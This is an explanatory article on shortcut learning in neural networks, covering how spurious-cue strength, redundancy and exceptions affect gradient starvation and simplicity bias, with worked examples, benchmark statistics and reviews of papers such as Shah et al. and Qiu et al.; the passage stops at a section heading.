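# Planted and natural shortcuts: how correlation strength, redundancy and partial predictiveness affect whether gradient training suppresses the harder feature

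## Planted and natural shortcuts, and how a cue is measured

Shortcut learning is the tendency of a machine-learning model to base its answers on a property that merely correlated with the right answer in the training data, rather than on the property the task is about. Most research on it concerns neural networks trained by gradient descent. The network makes a prediction for each training example, a formula called the loss measures the error, and gradient descent adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss. Because the loss depends only on the network's answers, two networks that give the same answers for different reasons have the same loss.

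Researchers broadly agree that networks often learn the easier of two predictive properties, but they disagree about what then happens to the harder one. Some hold that gradient training suppresses it as a rule, some that a few examples contradicting the easier property are enough to restore it, and some that how easy the easier property is to learn matters more than how often it predicts the label correctly. Many of the experiments behind these views use data in which the researchers inserted the easier property themselves, often so that it always predicted the label, which is rare in naturally collected data.

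Suppose a network has to name the animal in photographs of cows, which mostly stand on grass, and camels, which mostly stand on sand. Any property of the input that helps to predict the label is a cue (many papers write "feature"). The animal's shape is the core cue, the one the network is meant to use. The background is the shortcut. It is easier to learn and usually agrees with the label, but it is useless for a photograph of a cow on a beach. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) describes the same pattern with keyboards, which nearly always appear with a monitor. A classifier can still give a high "keyboard" score after someone erases the keyboard, because the monitor is still there.

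A shortcut is planted when the researcher chooses its strength, for example by cutting out the animals in a set of pictures and pasting exactly 95% of the cows onto grass. If the pictures come from farms and holiday albums instead, the background is a natural shortcut, and the researcher has to measure its strength by counting how many of the cows are on grass.

### Counting how often a cue is right

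A cue's predictiveness is the accuracy of the best classifier that uses only that cue. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) write it as ρ = Pr(y = sign(z)), the probability that the cue's numerical value z has the same sign as the label y (+1 or −1).

Correlation strength, λ, is the share of training examples in which the shortcut points to the right label. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) set λ when they generate their data. With probability λ they draw an example in which the two cues agree, and otherwise they draw one in which the cues disagree. At λ = 0.5 the shortcut is uninformative, and at λ = 1 it is always right. Some papers, such as *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026), instead report a correlation coefficient. When the two labels are equally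 common, this equals 2λ − 1, so agreement in 90% of examples is a correlation of 0.8.

Unequal class sizes make a cue's stated strength more ambiguous. Suppose there are 800 cows and 200 camels, with 95% of the cows on grass and 95% of the camels on sand. Then 40 cows and 190 camels are on sand, so only 83% of the animals on sand are camels, while 99% of those on grass are cows. "A 95% shortcut" may refer to the chance of the background given the animal or the chance of the animal given the background, and a classifier can use only the second.

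Exceptions are training examples in which the shortcut points the wrong way. One dataset can have more exceptions than another even though they make up a smaller share of its data. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists group sizes for 12 datasets, where a group is a combination of label and some other attribute. In MetaShift, a small set of cat and dog photographs, the smallest group has 196 pictures, or 8.6% of the training data. In CXRMultisite, a large set of chest X-rays, the smallest group has 574 pictures, or 0.2% of the data. A network would be better off with CXRMultisite if it needs a certain number of exceptions to learn from, but with MetaShift if it responds to their share.

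### A thousand photographs

Suppose we have 1,000 photographs, half of cows and half of camels, and the animal's shape always identifies it. We can sort the photographs by which cues are correct.

| | Background right in 100% | Background right in 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Shape right, background right | 1,000 | 950 |
| Shape right, background wrong | 0 | 50 |
| Shape wrong, background right | 0 | 0 |
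| Both wrong | 0 | 0 |

In the first column, a shape rule and a background rule give the same answer on every photograph. Both score 100% on the training set and would also score 100% on fresh photographs from the same source. Mucsányi and colleagues call such a training set underspecified. They also point out that people choose the task, so it can't be read off the data. If the aim had been to sort landscapes, the same 1,000 photographs and labels would have served, and shape would have been the misleading cue. So when a network trained on such data follows the background, nothing in the training set can show that this is a mistake.

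In the second column, a rule based on background misclassifies 50 photographs, while a rule based on shape misclassifies none. Those 50 photographs are the only evidence in the data that favours shape over background.

Redundancy is how much knowing one cue reduces what the other can add about the label. In the first column it is complete, because naming one of two equally common animals takes one bit of information and the background supplies all of it. In the second column the background supplies about 0.71 of a bit, leaving 0.29 for shape. Redundancy follows from λ when the core cue is perfect, but not when it is imperfect. If shape were right in 900 of the photographs and the background in 950, the number on which shape alone is right could be anything from 0 to 50, depending on how often the two cues fail on the same pictures. A dataset description that reports only the two accuracies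 is therefore not enough to determine redundancy.

### Why confident examples stop counting

Nearly all the experiments in this field train with cross-entropy loss. For one example, the loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the right label. The loss is very large for a confident wrong answer and close to zero for a confident right one. The gradient of the loss determines how strongly each example influences the weights, and with two classes it is scaled by 1 − p. This factor is 0.5 for an example on which the network is undecided (p = 0.5) and 0.01 for one it already gets right with 99% confidence.

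In the photograph example, suppose the network has learned the background first and has not yet begun to learn shape. At the start of training, every example had p = 0.5, so the 1,000 examples together pulled towards shape with a strength of 500. If the background always predicts the label correctly, the network's confidence can keep rising. The total pull towards shape falls to 10 at 99% confidence and to 1 at 99.9%, and it keeps shrinking without ever reaching zero.

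With the 95% background, overconfidence increases the loss on the exceptions too much, and Qiu and colleagues show that a background-only network does best by giving the background's label a probability of exactly λ, here 95%. The 950 agreeing photographs then pull with 0.05 each and the 50 exceptions with 0.95 each, so each group's pull totals 47.5. The two totals cancel on the weights that read the background, so those weights stop changing. On the weights that read shape, they add up to 95, which is 19% of the original 500 and matches the general factor that Qiu and colleagues derive, 4λ(1 − λ). The 50 exceptions, a twentieth of the data, supply half of this remaining pull.

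The calculation relies on the idealised assumption that one part of the network has finished learning the shortcut while the rest is still at zero. Qiu and colleagues make this assumption explicitly for their proof, but their experiments show that it can fail. When they used cues with a layered structure, in which simple parts help with the harder ones, the network learned the shortcut and the core cue at the same time.

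### Availability

Which cue a network learns first depends on availability, meaning how easily the network can extract the cue. Hermann and colleagues vary availability separately from predictiveness in two ways. Amplification multiplies the cue's scale, which in images corresponds to giving an object more pixels. Nesting passes the cue through layers of a random network, so a model has to undo the scrambling before it can use the cue.

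The reason scale matters is easiest to see in a linear classifier. When some linear rule gets every training example right, gradient descent on the logistic loss (cross-entropy for two classes) drifts towards the rule that brings every example past a fixed score with the smallest weights. Holstege and colleagues stretch the shortcut in their synthetic data by a factor of 5, so it reaches a given score with a fifth of the weight. This favours the shortcut even though it is right in only 90% of their training examples.

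Other researchers measure ease differently. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, count the straight pieces a decision boundary needs to separate the classes by one cue alone. In their example of white swans and bears, a nearly linear rule can sort most pictures by colour but fails on polar bears, while shape needs a more complicated boundary and gets almost everything right. Qiu and colleagues build cues from strings of +1s and −1s and let the label depend on the product of several entries. The more entries in the product, the longer a network takes to learn the rule. These measures may rank the same two cues differently, so "a much easier shortcut" in one paper may be only a mildly easier one in another. In natural photographs, no experimenter has set any of the controls.

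### Three things that people call suppression

Suppression here means that the core cue fares worse than it would without the shortcut. This can happen in three respects, each with its own test.

A network may learn the core cue later. A learning curve tests for this by tracking, at intervals during training, how well the network's predictions follow the core cue on data where the shortcut doesn't help. Qiu and colleagues count the training passes until the network's correlation with the core cue reaches 0.95, which means 97.5% of answers are right. They compare each count with the count at λ = 0.5. Without that comparison, a slow curve is weak evidence that the shortcut caused the delay, since the core cue may simply be hard to learn.

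Linear decoding tests whether a network represents the core cue more weakly. The experimenter freezes the network, replaces its last layer with a new linear classifier, and trains that classifier to predict the core cue from the network's internal representation. The classifier's accuracy is the cue's decodability. The data for the new classifier must be balanced so that the shortcut is right half the time; otherwise the classifier can score well by using the shortcut instead of the core cue. Decodability should also be compared with that of an untrained network, because above-chance accuracy can come from the random starting weights. Hermann and colleagues describe earlier work in which some cues could be decoded even from untrained networks, and the cue that was easiest to decode before training was typically the one the trained network favoured.

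Finally, a network may use the core cue less when it makes predictions. Reliance on a cue is how much the predictions change when someone alters that cue. Shah and colleagues give the cleanest test of this. In every test example, they replace one cue with the same cue from another randomly drawn example and leave the rest alone. In the photographs, that means putting each animal on the background of another picture. A network that relies only on shape keeps its accuracy, and one that relies only on background falls to 50%. Swapping the animals instead tests reliance on shape. Shah and colleagues also compare the raw scores before and after, since a cue can shift a network's confidence without changing any of its answers. They call a network invariant to a cue only if randomising that cue leaves the accuracy, the ranking of examples and the scores essentially unchanged.

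The results can disagree. In Qiu and colleagues' experiments, which supplied unlimited fresh examples, the shortcut greatly delayed learning of the core cue, but the networks' answers eventually fitted that cue perfectly, even at λ = 0.99. A network may also encode the core cue in a form that can be decoded but hardly use it, because the last layer gives it too little weight.

The third test is harder to interpret when both cues are imperfect. Some reliance on the shortcut is then correct, because the best possible classifier would use both cues. Hermann and colleagues therefore compute how much that classifier relies on the shortcut and count only reliance beyond that level as bias. The test is also harder to run on natural data. Randomising a planted cue takes a line of code, but Mucsányi and colleagues note that with natural data the experimenter needs outlines of the objects and software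 to paint over the gaps, and for text someone has to rewrite the sentences by hand.

Most benchmark papers report worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on whichever combination of label and shortcut scores lowest. This measures reliance on a shortcut only indirectly, because a low score can also reflect how few examples a group has. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned the language model BERT on MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs. It reached 82.5% accuracy on average and 65.7% on the worst group, even though it had fitted 99.9% of that group's training examples. They attributed the gap to some groups generalising worse than others.

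### How strong the shortcuts are in the usual datasets

The same few datasets recur in the literature. As late as October 2026, *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) listed Colored MNIST, Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments as widely used benchmarks. The table below adds MultiNLI and MNIST-CIFAR, which Shah and colleagues built. The Colored MNIST figures come from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), which introduced the version described here. The counts in the last four rows come from *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024), and the last column is calculated from them. The description of the CivilComments shortcut follows *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022).

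| Dataset | Core cue and its strength | Shortcut | Strength of the shortcut in training | Best accuracy from the shortcut alone (from always giving the commonest label) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-CIFAR | Photo of a car or a truck; right in 100% | Planted: a handwritten 0 or 1 in the same image | Right in 100%; no exceptions in 50,000 images | 100% (50%) |
| Colored MNIST | Digit 0–4 or 5–9; right in 75% | Planted: red or green ink | Right in 80% of one training set and 90% of the other | 80% and 90% (about 50%) |
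| Waterbirds | Kind of bird; sets the label | Planted: water or land behind the bird | Right in 95%; 240 exceptions in 4,795; of birds on water, 85% are waterbirds | 95.0% (76.8%) |
| CelebA | Blond hair or not; sets the label | Natural: gender | 98.0% of men are not blond, 24.2% of women are blond; 1,387 blond men in 162,770 | 85.1% (85.1%) |
| CivilComments | Toxic comment or not; sets the label | Natural: mention of a gender, race, religion or LGBT identity | 16.4% of comments with a mention are toxic, 7.9% of the others | 88.7% (88.7%) |
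| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it, or neither; sets the label | Natural: a negation word | 76.1% of pairs with such a word are contradictions, 30.0% of the others | 38.1% (33.4%) |

For the last four rows, we can say only that the core cue "sets the label." In principle, the cue therefore predicts the label perfectly, but a given network may not be able to extract all of it. On MultiNLI, the BERT model above reached only 82.5% accuracy, even with every cue available.

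The last column separates the planted shortcuts from the natural ones more sharply than the familiar percentages do. Each planted shortcut, taken alone, gets at least 80% of the training examples right, far more than always guessing the most common label would. The natural ones improve on that baseline by zero to five percentage points. In MultiNLI, for example, a negation word is a good sign of a contradiction, but it adds little accuracy because only 7% of the pairs contain one, and its absence gives little information about the label.

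Accuracy understates how useful such a cue is in training. A cue that moves the chance of a label from 8% to 16% doesn't change the best guess, but using it improves the predicted probabilities, which lowers the cross-entropy loss. Training therefore favors learning a natural shortcut of this kind, though much less strongly than in MNIST-CIFAR.

Researchers disagree about which datasets contain a shortcut. Sagawa and colleagues treat the negation words in MultiNLI as a standard example of a spurious correlation. Yang and colleagues use that category only when an attribute is much more common with one label than it is overall, and they put only four of their 12 datasets in it. Negation words occur in 16% of MultiNLI's contradictions and 7% of all its pairs, and Yang and colleagues classify the dataset as having attribute imbalance instead, meaning that one kind of input is rare.

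## The view that gradient training suppresses harder cues in general

In the example of the thousand photographs, the background always predicted the label, so the gradient for learning the animal's shape shrank as the network grew confident. People who hold the general view of suppression think this normally happens with any training data that contains an easier cue to the label.

### A theorem about rare cues

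Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) coined the term "gradient starvation" for this effect in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*. In their version, the losing cue was rare but not hard. Suppose every photograph of a cow shows grass, a tenth of them also show a cowbell, and the photographs of camels show neither. A bell is then perfect evidence for a cow, as grass is, but it appears less often.

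The weight on the bell can grow only on training steps that use a photograph with a bell, and in those photographs the grass has already raised the score, which shrinks the gradient. The weight on the grass grows on the same steps and on the other nine tenths as well. For a network with one hidden layer, Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that the score from the bell never exceeds a tenth of the score from the grass, provided that it is no more than a tenth at the start of training. More generally, if a share q of the cows wear a bell and the network gives a cow with grass alone a probability of c, a bell alone gets at most

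1 / (1 + ((1 − c)/c)^q).

With q = 0.1 and c = 99.99%, the ceiling is 72%. If one photograph in a hundred has a bell, the ceiling is 52%, barely better than guessing.

This ceiling rises as training goes on. With bells on half of the cows, it is 91% when the network's confidence about grass is 99%, and 99% when that confidence is 99.99%. So the theorem describes a delay, although Tachet des Combes and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that informative but rare cues "will not be learnt during training". The theorem also assumes that each hidden unit responds to only one of the two classes from the start, and it relies on a condition on the data, which they call very strong, that guarantees a straight boundary can separate the classes.

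They tested the idea on real photographs by brightening every dog and darkening every cat. A classifier trained on the altered pictures got 100% on altered test pictures and 43.2% on untouched ones, which is below chance. They attributed this to frequency, because the brightness cue was in every picture and features such as whiskers appeared in fewer. But brightness is also about the easiest property for a network to extract, so the experiment can't show whether the classifier neglected the other features because they were rarer or because they were harder to learn. The test also measured only what the classifier relied on, so the network may still have encoded information about whiskers.

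### Two crescents and a small gap

Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, applied the idea to weak cues instead of rare ones, starting with a two-dimensional example. Two classes of points form interlocking crescents, and a curved boundary that uses both horizontal and vertical position follows their shape best. They trained a network with 500 hidden units on two arrangements of these points. In the first, no straight line separates the crescents, and the network learned a curved boundary. In the second, a slight shift of the points opened a gap of 0.1, just enough for a straight line to pass through, and the network learned to separate the classes by horizontal position alone.

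Without the gap, any straight boundary leaves some points on the wrong side. The loss on those points grows as the network becomes more confident, so the network has to bend the boundary to reduce it. With the gap, a straight boundary classifies every point correctly, and the network can push its loss towards zero by scaling up its scores. The curve did not return with longer training, weight decay, dropout, batch normalisation, a different optimiser or a different architecture.

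A penalty on large scores, which Pezeshki and colleagues call spectral decoupling, brought the curved boundary back. The penalty raises the loss as the network grows more confident about a cue it already uses, so learning a second cue becomes the easier way to reduce the loss. The curve's return is good evidence that growing confidence had blocked the second cue. The arrangement without the gap is a problem for the general view, though, because a few points on the wrong side of the line were enough for the network to learn both cues. The rival view, that suppression weakens once the shortcut has exceptions, builds on this result.

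### The formal account

To prove a more general result, Pezeshki and colleagues replaced the network with a linear approximation, which is accurate for extremely wide networks whose weights barely move during training. The approximation's output is a weighted sum of fixed quantities that depend on the input and the starting weights. The singular value decomposition, a standard matrix factorisation, splits these quantities into independent directions. Each direction j has a strength s_j, and each training example contains some amount of that direction. The response z_j measures how much the trained network uses direction j to get the examples right.

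Direction 1 starves direction 2 if making direction 1 stronger lowers the trained network's final response to direction 2:

dz₂* / d(s₁²) < 0,

where the star marks the value at the end of training. The theorem covers two directions with s₁ larger than s₂, cross-entropy loss with a penalty on large weights, and examples that carry a little of both directions. Under those conditions the derivative is always negative. If every example carries only one direction, or if the two strengths are equal, the directions no longer interact in this way. In a demonstration with two data points, Pezeshki and colleagues held the second strength at 2 and raised the first from 2 to 6, and the final response to the second direction fell as the first one grew.

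Unlike the 2018 theorem, this one concerns the end of training, so it describes more than a delay. It is weaker in another way, because a negative derivative means only that the network uses the second cue less than it otherwise would, and it may still use that cue substantially. The directions depend on both the data and the network's starting weights, and they need not match anything a person would call a cue, such as "background" or "shape". A direction's strength rises with both its scale and the number of examples that carry it, so the theorem doesn't show whether ease or frequency matters more.

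Pezeshki and colleagues thought starvation could help when the strongest cue is as reliable in use as it was in training, because ignoring the weaker cues then protects the network from fitting noise. They illustrated the harmful case with a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network trained on the book can reach zero training loss by learning either to find the arrow or to play chess. They accepted that the network learns the arrow, but objected that nothing then pushes it to learn chess, although the information is on every page.

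### One simple cue against 249 harder ones

The strongest version of the claim is that the network ends up not using the harder cue at all. Its main support comes from experiments by Shah and colleagues in 2020. They built data in which they could set exactly how simple each cue was, measured by the number of straight pieces in its decision boundary.

Shah and colleagues built their datasets from cues that are each a single number. In a linear cue, positive examples have values between 0.1 and 1 and negative examples between −1 and −0.1, so one threshold separates the classes. In a slab cue, the classes occupy alternating bands along the line, so a cue with five bands needs four thresholds and one with seven needs six. A typical dataset has 50 cues per example, one linear and 49 five-band slabs, and each predicts the label perfectly. They then rotated the data at random, so that no input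 to the network corresponded to a single cue.

Shah and colleagues found the same result in fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks. When they randomised the linear cue across the test examples, the networks' AUC, which measures how well they rank positives above negatives, fell to chance (0.49 to 0.51). When they randomised all 49 slab cues at once, the AUC stayed at 1.00. The distribution of the networks' raw scores also hardly changed, so the slabs did not add confidence either. With the linear cue removed from the data, the same networks learned the slabs and reached 100% accuracy. Even with 249 slabs and one linear cue, a network with 2,000 hidden units relied on the linear cue alone.

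The effect occurs even without a linear cue. Networks trained on data with one five-band cue and many seven-band cues used only the five-band cue. The effect also persisted across four activation functions, three optimisers, dropout, weight decay, and starting weights from a tenth to ten times the usual size.

In one variation, Shah and colleagues started with networks that already relied on seven-band cues, or with blends of such a network and a random one, and trained them further on data that also contained a linear cue. Networks that started at least half random ended up relying only on the linear cue. Those that started closer to the band-trained network kept some reliance on the bands, but much less than before, and even the unblended band-trained network picked up the linear cue.

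MNIST-CIFAR extended the test to images by pairing digits with vehicles. Four image networks (MobileNetV2, GoogLeNet, ResNet50 and DenseNet121) all used only the digits. Randomising the digits lowered the ranking score to between 0.50 and 0.52, while randomising the vehicles left it at 1.00. GoogLeNet reached 95.4% on the car-or-truck task when the vehicles were the only cue, so they were not too hard to learn. The results were similar with other digits, and with planes and ships in place of cars and trucks.

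Shah and colleagues stopped training once the loss fell below 0.01, or after 500 passes through the data. At that loss, the gradient towards using the vehicles is roughly 2% of its initial size, so their result doesn't rule out the network learning to use them very slowly with more training. Yunis's doctoral thesis, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), partly addresses this possibility. It reports that a small fully connected network trained on MNIST-CIFAR for 2,000 passes also relied entirely on the digits.

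### The theorem for networks with one hidden layer

Shah and colleagues also proved a version of the result. In the data for their proof, the first number of each example equals the label, +1 or −1. The second, a three-band slab, is 0 for every negative example and +1 or −1 with equal chance for every positive one. The remaining d − 2 numbers are random noise. The network has k hidden units with ReLU activation, which outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones through unchanged. Training changes only the first layer of weights.

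After a number of training steps that does not grow with d, the weights on the linear cue are about 2/√k in size. The weights on the slab cue are smaller by a factor of roughly √d and have hardly moved from their starting values. The error on new data is close to zero. The result holds even for networks with far more hidden units than they need.

Part of the reason is that the slab cue is +1 as often as −1 among the positives, so on average it gives a nearly random network almost no consistent direction. With the linear cue, every example pushes the weights in the same direction from the first step. The network can use the slab only after some hidden units have specialised in its left band and others in its right, and by then it has already learned to classify the training examples with the linear cue.

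The theorem uses hinge loss instead of cross-entropy. Hinge loss is zero for any example whose score is at least 1 on the correct side, so such an example contributes no gradient. With weights of the size given in the theorem, the linear cue alone brings the score to about 1, where the gradient disappears, so hinge loss favours total suppression. Under cross-entropy the gradient never quite reaches zero, so a cue that the network has barely used after the theorem's few steps could in principle still grow.

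### When the simple cue is right only 95% of the time

Shah and colleagues also ran an important experiment in which the simple cue, unlike in their experiments described so far, sometimes failed. In about 4,000 of the 40,000 training examples, the cue's linear value was drawn at random between −0.1 and 0.1, in the gap between the classes, where it does not help predict the label. The best rule based on this cue can only guess on those examples, so it gets 95% overall. Each of the other 49 numbers was a seven-band slab that predicted the label perfectly.

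For each of six fully connected networks, they tried 180 combinations of training settings and chose the one that did best on held-out data. Accuracy was 98.4% to 99.9% on the training data and 94.0% to 94.9% on new data, about what the linear cue alone allows. Randomising that cue reduced accuracy to 50%. Networks trained on the slabs alone got nearly 100% on new data. So adding a simple, imperfect cue made these networks worse at the task even on data from the same source, and tuning within the grid did not fix this.

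A rule that used only the linear cue would misclassify about 2,000 of the 40,000 training examples, but the networks misclassified between about 40 and 640. They had therefore fitted most of the examples whose labels the linear cue did not determine, yet they did no better than guessing on new examples of the same kind. Shah and colleagues describe this as overfitting to the noise in the linear cue. They note that stronger weight decay prevents it and leaves training accuracy, like test accuracy, at 95%.

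The experiments did not track what the networks learned from those 4,000 examples, so this explanation is an inference. A network that has learned only the linear cue is undecided on all of them. Each then pulls on the weights with a strength of 0.5, for a total of 2,000, which is a tenth of the total pull at the start of training. That gradient lasted until the network had fitted the examples, so it did not fade in the way starvation requires. Every one of the examples contained 49 perfect slab cues, yet the networks seem to have used the gradient to fit details of individual examples instead of learning a rule that would generalise. If so, starvation can't be the whole explanation of this result, and something must also have made fitting individual examples easier than learning a slab. That is part of the question of when networks memorise exceptions.

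The failure to learn the slabs could be partly due to a shortage of data. The networks that learned the slabs without the linear cue had all 40,000 examples to learn from, but with the cue present, only 4,000 still produced much gradient. Shah and colleagues do not report whether 4,000 examples are enough to learn a seven-band cue among 50 numbers. They do report that 6,000 were enough in a different dataset with 20 numbers, which suggests that 4,000 might be close to the minimum needed here. A larger training set with the same 95% cue might therefore give a different result.

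The cue's imperfection was also of a mild kind. In the uninformative examples, the linear value lay in a narrow band that contained no other examples, so a network could in principle tell when the cue was uninformative. But in a photograph of a cow on a beach, the sand is as clear as it is behind a camel, so a network cannot tell from the sand that the cue is misleading.

### How far the experiments reach

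Shah and colleagues claim less than some later citations suggest. They "conjecture" that the pitfalls of simplicity bias hold more widely across datasets and domains, and they say their conclusions "could" be justifiable beyond the data they built. They also note that their search over training settings doesn't show that the bias is unavoidable.

The reviewers for the NeurIPS 2020 machine-learning conference still thought the first version of the paper by Shah and colleagues claimed too much. One of the four objected to its repeated use of "explains" for phenomena in natural data, and lowered the score because the authors' reply had not dealt with the overclaiming. Another argued that someone can always construct a dataset on which a learner with a given preference will fail, so the existence of such datasets is unsurprising and what matters is whether real data resembles them. That reviewer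 thought MNIST-CIFAR was a step in the right direction but not enough alone, and raised the score by one point after the authors argued that their data was realistic and agreed to limit their claims. The reviewers mostly liked the paper, though, and two supported publication throughout, one of them enthusiastic about the number of architectures and settings.

The objection about constructed data seems right to me as a limit on scope, though "no free lunch" is too quick as a dismissal.

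The networks in these experiments had ample capacity and enough data to learn every cue, and using all the cues would have made their decision boundaries much harder to upset with small changes to the input. They still used only one. This is evidence about gradient training, whatever real data looks like, but it does not show how often natural cues differ as much in difficulty, or overlap as completely, as a handwritten digit and a photograph of a truck.

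### Forcing a network off the digits

The most recent return to MNIST-CIFAR tests whether gradient training can extract the vehicles from this data at all. A weight matrix can be broken down into a ranked list of directions, each with a number for how strongly the matrix amplifies an input along it. Yunis treats the top-ranked directions as the main things a network has learned, and blocks them one batch at a time. The procedure has four steps:

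1. Train a four-layer fully connected network on MNIST-CIFAR in the ordinary way.
2. Take the three top-ranked input directions from each weight matrix except the last.
3. Start again from fresh random weights, and at every training step remove any part of the update, and of the weights, that lies along the stored directions.
4. Add the new network's top three directions to the store and repeat, for up to 50 rounds.

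To see which half of the image each network used, Yunis replaced either the digit or the vehicle with the one from the other class and kept the label fixed. In the first rounds, swapping the digit caused errors on nearly 100% of images, and swapping the vehicle changed nothing. The top two directions in the first network's first layer looked like detectors for the two digits, with little signal in the vehicle half. Networks in the middle rounds learned finer and finer strokes of the digits. The networks began to use the vehicles only in late rounds, when most of the usable digit information was blocked. Swapping the vehicle then caused errors on more than 60% of images, and swapping the digit on fewer than half.

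So the top-ranked directions of an ordinarily trained network encode the digits, and the vehicles become usable only once those directions are no longer available. The thesis confirms the 2020 result about which cue networks rely on. It also extends that result to Muon, a 2024 optimiser that gives weaker directions relatively larger updates, because a network trained with Muon did not come to rely on the vehicles either. But the thesis contradicts the idea that gradient descent cannot learn the harder cue from data in which an easier one is always right. Over the rounds, the networks came to depend on the harder half, and their error on new images rose as they did.

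The evidence about what the networks represent is weaker. Yunis trained linear classifiers to tell cars from trucks using the middle layers of five networks at a time. They reached 65.1% accuracy for networks from early rounds and 69.3% for networks from late rounds, with a spread of 3.9 points on the second figure. The early figure is well above 50%, but it does not establish that networks relying wholly on digits still encode something about the vehicles. Yunis warns that both figures are probably too high, since the added classifier is nearly as large as the network itself, and the comparison does not include an untrained network.

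The procedure did not carry over to larger networks. Yunis trained groups of ten ResNet-18 image classifiers on ten ImageNet classes, then measured how accurately a linear classifier could label images from another dataset, CIFAR-100, using their representations. Accuracy was 30.4% for ten networks trained with blocked directions and 29.8% for ten ordinary networks that differed only in their random starting weights. A single network four times as wide reached 25.1%.

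Of the natural-image evidence here, the last comparison comes closest to supporting the general view, since it suggests that one training run leaves useful information unlearned even in a larger network. But the ten ordinary networks gained from their differences, so what a run leaves out depends partly on its random start. Shah and colleagues saw the same thing in data where all the slab cues were equally simple. Separately trained networks relied on different slabs, and averaging their predictions helped. When one cue was clearly simpler, every network relied on that one, and averaging ten of them gained nothing. Natural images probably contain both situations, and the ImageNet result doesn't show how much of the missing information was harder to learn and how much was missed because of the random start.

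## The view that suppression weakens once the shortcut has exceptions

In the original MNIST-CIFAR data, the digit matched the label in every image, and the networks ignored the vehicles. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, repeated the experiment with digits that did not match the label in 1% or 5% of the training images. A linear classifier could then identify the vehicles from the networks' internal representation almost as accurately as a network trained on vehicles alone.

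The view behind this work is that a shortcut suppresses the core cue completely only if it has no exceptions. An imperfect shortcut delays learning of the core cue and may still dominate the network's answers, but the gradient towards the core cue never vanishes, so the network eventually learns it. In the crescents experiment of Pezeshki and colleagues, a few points on the wrong side of the straight line were enough to bring back the curved boundary, which fits this view.

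### The gradient that exceptions leave

With the 95% background, 19% of the gradient towards the animal's shape survived. Qiu and colleagues derive the general factor, again starting from a network that has learned only the shortcut. Write s for the shortcut's value and y for the label, both +1 or −1, and suppose the network outputs the score g·s for some number g. The logistic function φ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the score into a probability. The shortcut is right in a share λ of the examples, so the average loss is

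−λ log φ(g) − (1 − λ) log φ(−g).

This is lowest where φ(g) = λ, which means g = log(λ/(1 − λ)). At λ = 0.95 the best score is 2.94.

Now add the rest of the network, whose output h is still close to zero, and let w be one of its weights. Each example pushes w in proportion to (1 − p) · y · ∂h/∂w, where p is again the probability of the right label and ∂h/∂w is the effect of w on the score. When the two cues agree, 1 − p equals 1 − λ. For an exception it equals λ. Weighting each kind of example by how common it is, the total push on w is

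λ(1 − λ) · (average over agreeing examples) + (1 − λ)λ · (average over exceptions).

The two averages now have the same weight, however rare the exceptions are. Their weighted sum is therefore 2λ(1 − λ) times the average over a balanced dataset, in which the shortcut is right half the time. If the shortcut had been uninformative from the start, the network would have given both classes equal probability on every example, and the factor would have been 1/2. The first factor is 4λ(1 − λ) times the second, so the exceptions push w in the same direction as balanced data would, but more weakly.

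| λ | Exceptions per 1,000 examples | Best score from the shortcut alone | Gradient left for the core cue, 4λ(1 − λ) | The same, once the network is confident in the core cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 500 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 400 | 0.41 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 0.8 | 200 | 1.39 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 2.20 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| 0.95 | 50 | 2.94 | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 4.60 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
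| 1 | 0 | no limit | 0 | 0 |

The last column covers a later stage, when the core part of the network has also begun to contribute. Qiu and colleagues give a general expression for the slow-down, and their plot of it shows the slow-down easing as training goes on. For a network that is already confident in the core cue, the expression works out to the square root of the initial factor. A 99% shortcut therefore cuts the gradient to 1/25 of its size at first and to 1/5 near the end.

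In the table, a shortcut that is right 60% of the time barely reduces the gradient. Above 95%, the factor is roughly four times the share of exceptions, so halving that share halves the gradient. The number of exceptions doesn't affect the factor, because the calculation assumes an endless supply of fresh examples. The step from 0.99 to 1 is a different kind of change from the others, because at 0.99 the remaining gradient is small but persists until the network finds something that predicts the exceptions.

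The derivation also assumes that the core cue is always right. *Freeze then Train* (2022) drops that assumption. Its theory implies that ordinary training learns the core cue only if that cue leaves much less of the label unpredictable than the shortcut does. In its experiments on two-image data like MNIST-CIFAR, ordinary training helped when the core cue was less noisy than the shortcut and did harm when it was noisier. 4λ(1 − λ) is therefore probably an optimistic estimate for natural data, which includes mislabeled pictures and blurred photographs.

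### Two kinds of artificial cue

Qiu and colleagues tested the theory on their strings of +1s and −1s, which let them set the strength of the shortcut and the difficulty of each cue independently. One block of entries determines the core cue, a second block determines the shortcut, and the rest are noise.

In the parity version, a cue is the product of all the entries in its block. Flipping any one entry flips the product, so three of the four relevant entries give a network no information about the answer. The time to learn a parity grows exponentially with the size of the block.

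The staircase version is easier to learn, because the learning time grows only polynomially with the number of entries. With three entries, the cue is +1 if x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ is at least zero, and −1 otherwise. The first entry alone matches the cue in three cases out of four, and learning it makes the second easier to find. Qiu and colleagues think this layered structure is closer to real tasks, and note that the loss curves look more like those from real datasets.

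Most of the experiments use a network with one hidden layer of 100 units. In a typical parity experiment, the shortcut has four entries and the core cue has ten. In a typical staircase experiment, the shortcut has seven and the core cue has fourteen.

### Which cue the network learns first

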